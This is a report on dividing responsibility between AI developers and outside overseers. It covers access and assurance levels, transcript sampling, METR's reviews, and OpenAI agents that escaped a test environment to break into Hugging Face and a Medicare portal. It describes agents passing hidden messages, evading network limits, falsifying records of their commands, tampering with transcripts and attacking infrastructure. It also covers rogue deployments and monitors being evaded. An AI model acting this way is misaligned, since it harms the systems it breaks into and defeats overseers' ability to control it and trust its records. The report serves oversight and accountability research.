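# Dividing responsibility between AI developers and outside overseers who see only part of a system

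## Developers, outside overseers and what each can see

A small number of companies build advanced AI systems and hold most of the evidence about how those systems behave. Outsiders check part of that behaviour. Some test systems before release, some audit companies' safety practices, and some are government regulators enforcing a law. Nearly all of them see only a fraction of the evidence, often chosen by the developer. When a system does harm, it is unclear who is responsible, because the company may have known something that the overseer never saw and may never have asked about. Financial audit, medical device certification and aviation faced the same problem long before AI, and each handles it in its own way.

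### The parties and the evidence they hold

Here, a developer is the organisation that trains an AI system and controls the records of its behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, also counts as developers companies that significantly extend an existing model's abilities. A deployer uses a developer's system in its own work or product, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The roles overlap because developers also use their own models internally, sometimes including unreleased ones.

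An outside overseer is any body outside the developer that checks the system. An evaluator measures what a system does, typically by setting it tasks and scoring the results. An auditor examines an organisation's records, practices and claims, and gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets some standard. A certifier decides whether a product meets the requirements for sale. A regulator is a public authority and, unlike a private evaluator, can usually require information by law.

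The developer has by far the widest range of evidence: training records, the model's internal workings, transcripts of what its own AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) did inside the company, logs of past incidents, and whatever its staff know but never wrote down. A deployer sees the system's outputs in its own setting and customers' complaints. An evaluator sees the outputs of its own tests and anything the developer supplies. Auditors also have documents and interviews, and regulators also have the filings that a law requires. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) rightly notes that nobody sees everything, including the developer, because users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that controlled tests never bring out. This report calls the overseer's position partial visibility. It differs from the developer's position because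 the developer can often decide what the overseer doesn't see. The difference is greatest for systems that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the risks of such systems and no outsider would be in a position to notice.

On the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, separates two jobs that are often both called "assessment". One is generating facts, for example by attacking a safeguard to see whether it holds, and the other is analysing evidence, much of it supplied by the company, to reach a conclusion about risk. He suspects that in the period of greatest risk, only a small share of the relevant facts should come from outsiders, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right, overseers will mostly reason from records that someone else wrote.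 The public sees even less than the overseer when an assessor's published report leaves out facts that its conclusion rests on. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as an accusation.

### Duties and kinds of responsibility

Suppose a developer sells a bank an agent that handles payments. The developer's engineers have seen the agent alter its own activity log in a handful of internal tests. An outside evaluator tests the agent before the sale but isn't told about this.

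The duty to disclose means handing over relevant information without being asked, and here it would require the developer to tell both the bank and the evaluator. The duty to inquire requires the overseer to ask for information that it needs and does not have. Unexplained gaps in the logs that reach the evaluator are a red flag, a sign of trouble that would lead a careful overseer to look further. The duty to report means passing a finding on to an authority, an affected party or the public, and it can apply to the evaluator as well as the developer.

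None of these duties can replace the others. An evaluator cannot ask for a test record it has no reason to suspect exists, so inquiry alone may never reveal what the engineers saw. Disclosure alone leaves the developer to judge what is relevant. An evaluator that asks and gets an honest answer may learn about the fault but be unable to warn the bank because it signed a confidentiality agreement.

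Now the agent sends customers' money to the wrong accounts and erases the entries. Who caused the harm is a question about what happened. The developer's training contributed, and so did the bank's decision to let the agent make payments unsupervised. The evaluator's test caused nothing, though a better test might have prevented the loss. Answerability is having to explain and justify one's conduct, whether or not a penalty follows, and all three parties are answerable here: the evaluator, for instance, for what it tested and how confidently it worded its conclusion. Liability is legal exposure to damages, fines or punishment. It depends on statutes, contracts and what a court can establish, and it need not track the other two. The bank may owe its customers their money even if it was careful throughout, while the evaluator, which has no contract with those customers, may owe them nothing.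 (Who ought to bear the loss is a further question with a theory of its own.)

### Kinds of access

An overseer's fair share of responsibility depends on what it could see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds the rest, including the activations, which are the numbers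 the network computes as it runs. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will operate, and the developer's test results and safeguards. The time allowed also varies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, two of Anthropic's 2025 models, had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

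Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels. At Level 1, the evaluator has black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the safety filters. The evaluator receives only assertions about the developer's internal test results. This level supports basic assurance, but the evaluator will probably find only obvious weaknesses. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests. The evaluator can use fine-tuning to draw out abilities that ordinary questioning would miss, which gives it a firmer estimate of the worst the model can do. Level 3 adds white-box access, more than 20 business days, and the developer's full internal reports and transcripts. It probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's limits, but according to the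 paper, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

The transcripts at Level 3 may matter more than the activations for dividing responsibility, because an evaluator needs Level 3 access to compare what the developer reported with what the developer's tests recorded. At lower levels, the evaluator relies to some degree on attestation, a developer's formal statement vouching for a fact that the overseer has not verified. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could only repeat that statement without vouching for it.

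The labels are not settled. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought at Level 2 rather than Level 1, as in the original. Saying only that an evaluator had "Level 1 access" therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning.

Charnock and colleagues mostly doubt that an overseer can make up for poor access with more of another resource. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model under audit. When the task was to estimate how differently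 a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. When the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. Both tasks used small, purpose-built classifiers, so the exact trade-offs can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial model. The pattern still makes sense, because more queries reduce the noise in genuine answers but help much less when someone has swapped the answers.

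Developers have reasons to limit outside access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks that come with it, including theft of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that evaluators work inside developers with access like an employee's. They would get what they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would have to share that reason. This would leave a record, useful after a failure, of who requested what and why the developer refused.

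### The AI Assurance Levels

An Access Level describes what an evaluator receives, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The higher AALs cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. They are meant to address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, which is judging the whole from a part that is not enough to judge it by. This can happen even when nobody hides anything. An auditor may check the flagship product but not a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. Or the auditor may test the right model, and a month later the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool.

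| Level | What the auditor has | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
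| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks; tamper-evident logs; hardware verification; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

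In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended that every developer of advanced AI undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the few leading developers move up to AAL-2 soon. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from about $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

Overseers could realistically work only at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, and audits at either level are better at finding mistakes than lies. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the areas it sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

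### Reading 200 transcripts out of 1,000

Suppose a developer holds 1,000 transcripts of an agent's sessions, and either 10 of them show misconduct or none do. An overseer initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. It reads 200 of the transcripts and finds no misconduct, and it would have recognised any that was there.

If the overseer drew the 200 at random, 800 transcripts remain unread. The first of the 10 bad ones falls among the unread with probability 800/1000, the second with probability 799/999, and so on, which gives the chance of missing all 10:

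(800/1000) × (799/999) × … × (791/991) ≈ 0.106

A clean sample is certain if there is no misconduct and has a chance of about 11% if there is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the misconduct exists falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.106) / (0.5 × 0.106 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. The overseer has read a fifth of the material and learned a good deal.

Suppose instead that the developer picks the 200 transcripts. At least 990 are harmless, so a developer that wants to hide the 10 showing misconduct can always do so. The overseer would then see a clean sample whether or not the misconduct exists, and its estimate would stay at 50%. Who selects the transcripts can matter more than how many the overseer reads. Even 990 transcripts picked by such a developer would leave the estimate at 50%, whereas 50 clean ones drawn at random would lower it to about 37%.

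Many developers will not be hiding anything. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a one in four chance that a developer with misconduct to hide would screen the sample, and otherwise expects a fair draw. A clean sample then lowers its estimate of the chance of misconduct from 50% to about 25%. The size of that drop depends on how much the overseer trusts the developer, and the developer's trustworthiness is part of what the overseer came to check. A sample can also mislead when everyone acts in good faith. If staff take the 200 from the team that keeps the tidiest records, and the misconduct happened elsewhere, the sample will still be clean.

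Random drawing works only if the 1,000 transcripts are all there are. If the developer logs only some sessions, or the agent can edit the log, no method of drawing from the log can make up for that. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an internal audit that relies on the provider's own logs and on AI from the same model family as the system under audit. In the worst case, that audit reveals nothing. The result comes from a model, not from measurements of real audits, but it follows the same logic as the hand-picked 200.

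Developers can select assessors and reports as well as transcripts. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), studies of early audits found many in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might be able to veto publication of a bad result. If unfavourable reports never appear, a reader learns little from the favourable ones, just as with hand-picked transcripts. A narrow scope can amount to a scope limitation, a restriction that stops an overseer from examining something its conclusion depends on.

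Deciding what to conclude is harder for an overseer when the developer refuses to show it something. Buck sees a dilemma here. If the overseer gives its best guess, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off keeping quiet. If it marks developers down for silence, its ratings no longer mean what they appear to mean, and developers can easily discredit them. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind thought the ratings less credible as a result. An overseer can at least report its estimate of the risk separately from a list of what the developer would not let it see.

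## What OpenAI knew and whom it told after its agents entered Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack an outside company. About three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI held the agents' records in both cases, so the organisations whose systems they entered depended on OpenAI to explain much of what had happened.

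### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, describes at length the weeks before the attack. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used the same service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Around that time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

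Only OpenAI could have acted on this in May. No outsider knew to ask about notes on an internal server, so the team that saw them had to report them. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training workload wrote files to Hugging Face's platform, using Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. But if anyone at OpenAI noticed the activity at the time, the company should have told Hugging Face, which was affected six weeks before the break-in.

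On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because two weeks before the break-in, people who could have recommended ending the run understood roughly what the agents were doing. OpenAI describes the alert in its technical report but not in the 16-event timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post it published the same day.

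Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked the package service offline, and the next day responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had regained internet access and started a new message board.

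OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on June 27. Because several people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening, a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express overstates the ignorance when it describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, which is closer to OpenAI's own account.

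OpenAI handled the software flaw much better than the behaviour that exposed it. Security researchers customarily tell a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can be fixed, and OpenAI did so within about a day. It had no equally clear practice to follow for agents that passed each other notes and got onto the internet. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that its earlier rules did not settle either point.

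OpenAI had no clear legal or contractual duty to report the incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the New York Times that companies still report such incidents voluntarily, although some American states have passed incident-reporting laws. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so a contract could also have required it to warn the company, but OpenAI cites none and describes its later contacts with Hugging Face as part of its incident response.

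OpenAI concedes in hindsight that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It had some reason to restart the tests, since it runs them with safeguards off to learn before release how dangerous a model could be, and its staff had closed the routes they had found. But closing those routes didn't address whatever had led the agents to look for routes, and they found another within about a day. Anyone who had considered the May and June observations together with the July compromise would have had good reason to keep the tests off until they understood the behaviour.

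### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and on July 16 disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research infrastructure, which its agents were by then also attacking. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

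Either company might have traced the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner. Some OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet, so news of an attack by an AI agent was a warning sign, and OpenAI could have searched its test logs for Hugging Face on July 17. Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about the server address, if its investigators had noticed and recognised it by then. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public on July 21.

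OpenAI informed the public in stages. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It called the findings preliminary and did not mention the observation in May, the alert in June or the outage in July. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the company had no earlier warning. On July 28, OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts at four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests, and it promised to notify the services' owners. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, it described how the message boards had begun in May. The technical report, published on August 26 alongside a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, included the late-May observation and the June alert.

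### The Medicare portal

According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the Australian incident took place on June 18. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Australian officials said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. They knew of no access to anyone's personal Medicare information.

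OpenAI notified the government, but the entry has no date for the notice or for OpenAI's discovery of the access. Both dates matter more for judging OpenAI than June 18 does. If OpenAI discovered the access within days and then waited months to tell anyone, it failed to report promptly. It may instead have found the access much later, while searching old records, and told the government straight away, in which case it failed to monitor its agents. A legal reporting deadline would help only with slow reporting, because the time limit usually runs from when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI's July 28 update did not mention the portal, which is unsurprising if OpenAI had not yet found the access.

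The government had some chance of noticing the intrusion on its own, from the repeated blocks or the new files on its server. But it needed OpenAI's records to learn what task the agent was working on and whether other agents had done the same elsewhere.

OpenAI may well have had no legal duty to tell the government anything. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses what Australian criminal law and privacy law could mean for cases in which an AI system helps to get into data without permission. Privacy laws that require notice of a breach generally protect personal information and bind the organisation that holds it. Here that organisation would be the government, and its officials knew of no personal information involved.

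### The terms of METR's investigation

On July 29, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

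The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. METR had proposed close equivalents of the other six in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had also wanted investigators to ask how an agent's motives arose from its training. The agreement left that out. It also excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

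OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from July 7 or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's short summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both give the period as a single week. The full period included the June 27 alert and the decision to restart the tests. But none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff knew or decided, so METR had no mandate to examine the alert or the decision.

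On July 20, OpenAI made the copy of the message board that METR later studied. By July 19, agents had administrator control of the system that ran the board and could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had, partly because it had never seen an agent succeed in deleting one, but it had no transcripts from July 14 to 19 and could not check. This was a scope limitation in the strict sense, because confidence in the copy depended on events that METR was not allowed to study.

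### Six days on site

METR's team was to spend two days at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited the team back for August 5 and 6, and again for August 15 and 16, after METR had raised questions about the data and written about gaps in it. According to the New York Times, the investigators could study the logs only in the offices. Cotra said they stayed until ten each night and understood some large points, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. For much of the investigation, METR thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of some project. On the third visit, it learned that the word was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work.

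The return visits also changed who chose the evidence and how. On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set helps an investigator follow an attack but is a poor guide to how common any behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI ran one simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts. Together with the earlier set, that made about 1,300.

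METR then tested the larger collection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, although the collection contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because some transcripts had gaps. A sample of 100 can support such a claim only if nearly every message matches a transcript. If all 100 match, the true share is unlikely to be below 97%, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05.

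METR did not have to trust the search because it could compare the results with another record, which is a good way to deal with evidence that a developer has selected. But both records came from OpenAI, and the comparison could not find agents that had communicated somewhere else. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the forbidden messages sent through the package service. METR considered this plausible but did not investigate it carefully. METR relied partly on OpenAI's attestation that nothing had been redacted from the transcripts, and it saw no sign of redaction.

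METR's access didn't match any single level on the scale of Access Levels. It read full transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues place at Level 3. But it could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which is less access than Level 1 provides. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. METR could request datasets but not retrieve them itself from OpenAI's systems, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

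### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, so they had to hand most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewing agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

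METR found serious errors in this work. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and METR took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but the report did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

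Some of METR's figures depend heavily on how these agents sorted the evidence. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents in its collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria had produced estimates of around 50%. It found 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of a command, and knows its search missed others. The basic account is more reliable because thousands of messages and many quoted passages support it.

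The finding in Greenblatt's summary that the attacking agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans needs more caution, because it came from an AI search and METR itself worried that its analysis agents described deception too charitably. METR also accepted that it might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter objected that relying on AI analysis would fail completely against AI systems that really were conspiring. METR's answer is that nobody could have examined so much material without AI help in the time OpenAI had set.

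### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed to let METR publish the general scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version and withheld the rest, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the withheld passages. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers tell which cuts affect the findings.

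OpenAI could also influence the report without redacting it. It commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says in a footnote that it was aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

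### Two reports on one incident

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. METR's own report came out the same day and only partly overlaps with OpenAI's.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | May to July | July 7 to 13 |
| What staff noticed and decided | The late-May observation, the June alert and the July response | Outside the agreed questions |
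| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | A summary | A detailed account with counts and quotations |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems up to July 19 | An account of the main events | Out of scope |
| How training led to the behaviour | OpenAI's own analysis | Out of scope |
| Safeguards and remedies | OpenAI's own assessment and plan | Out of scope |

The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the subjects that bear most directly on its responsibility. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and METR could not test that claim. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

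Where the reports overlap, their differences show the value of a second investigator. In July, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to agents fixated on finding ExploitGym solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. It based this on evidence that many already had the answers and that their reasoning showed concern that the scorer would reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI's August blog post also gives this explanation but still names the search for solutions as a primary driver.

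OpenAI's and METR's accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, although all of them were small and obvious tests. Both can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received; otherwise, OpenAI's statement is wrong.

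OpenAI says the collaboration sets an important precedent, and METR praised the company for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was less satisfied, although one of his staff had taken part. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of events and arguably not the most important, since the agents' attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was probably a better indication of how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that secrecy is no excuse for limiting outside access, because outside experts gain access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their intellectual property.

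A LessWrong commenter went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite METR again. That goes too far if it means that METR's findings merely repeat OpenAI's, which they plainly don't. But METR was there by invitation and had no power to insist on more evidence, though OpenAI often supplied it when asked. The commenter wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, with access that a company can't refuse once an incident is serious enough.

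## METR's reviews of Anthropic and other developers

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was part of a series of reviews that began in 2023. In the earliest reviews, METR could not share its findings outside the companies. By October 2026, six of its staff had Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic had given up the right to block their findings. METR describes the terms of its reviews in unusual detail, so readers can see how each change affected what it could learn and what it could tell the public.

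### The 2023 pilots

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its first work with developers was a set of pilots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4, but the team could not fine-tune them. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and had other improvements relevant to its tests.

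METR later said that this work was not an audit, as some people had believed. The team had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release a model. METR particularly wanted to correct the belief that it had official oversight of all the developers and would speak up if it found something very concerning.

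That correction mattered because only the developers could have warned anyone of an alarming result, and only they would have been accountable for staying silent. People who believed an auditor was watching might have worried less than they should have.

### The October 2025 review

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of its models committing sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) at the same time. METR mostly judged the argument and evidence that Anthropic had assembled, which is the second of the two jobs that Buck separates.

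Anthropic gave METR both the unredacted draft and the version with its planned cuts. It also shared an internal team's critique, samples of data from its alignment tests, and its evidence for deciding that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which listed the assumptions behind METR's conclusions, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Two of the assumptions were that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.

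One of Anthropic's first answers to METR was probably wrong. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, and Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, so that anyone monitoring its reasoning sees less than they think. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

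Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR. It seems to have answered before checking its own training closely enough. But if METR had accepted the answer, it would have reviewed the report based on a false assumption. Only Anthropic could search the training records, so it was responsible for the first answer. METR was responsible for following up. The follow-up worked because Anthropic looked again and reported what it found, which METR could not have forced it to do.

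METR also tried to check the answers with people who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one employee can confirm little about a whole company. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

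METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version listed 9 and 3, mostly because Anthropic addressed points that METR raised. The changes improved Anthropic's report, but readers saw a more careful argument than the one Anthropic first produced, and they know this only because METR published the earlier counts.

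Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added a summary. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing.

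METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and judged the redactions by the same four criteria. It saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

A report can also have no redactions and still leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, and METR had no redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished tests of its models' research ability, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the report only summarised. METR had seen some of this material in other work but did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Criteria for judging redactions are of little use when a company leaves evidence out of a report from the start.

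### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

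Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR also drew on an attack exercise at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had proposed. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In this exercise METR found facts itself, which it had done much less in the 2025 review.

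METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR sent the companies the public report a week in advance, but they had no right to approve it. Before approving any non-public information for publication, each company could also make what METR calls a "silent exit", leaving the project without explanation and with METR's agreement not to announce the departure.

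Letting companies leave silently gives them some control over what readers see, as when a developer chooses which transcripts an overseer reads. A company that disliked its private report had more reason to leave than one that received a favorable report. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth started and left. Without the option to leave silently, METR might not have persuaded all four to join, and a report on four volunteers is better than none. But the report should not make anyone more confident about companies that do not appear in it.

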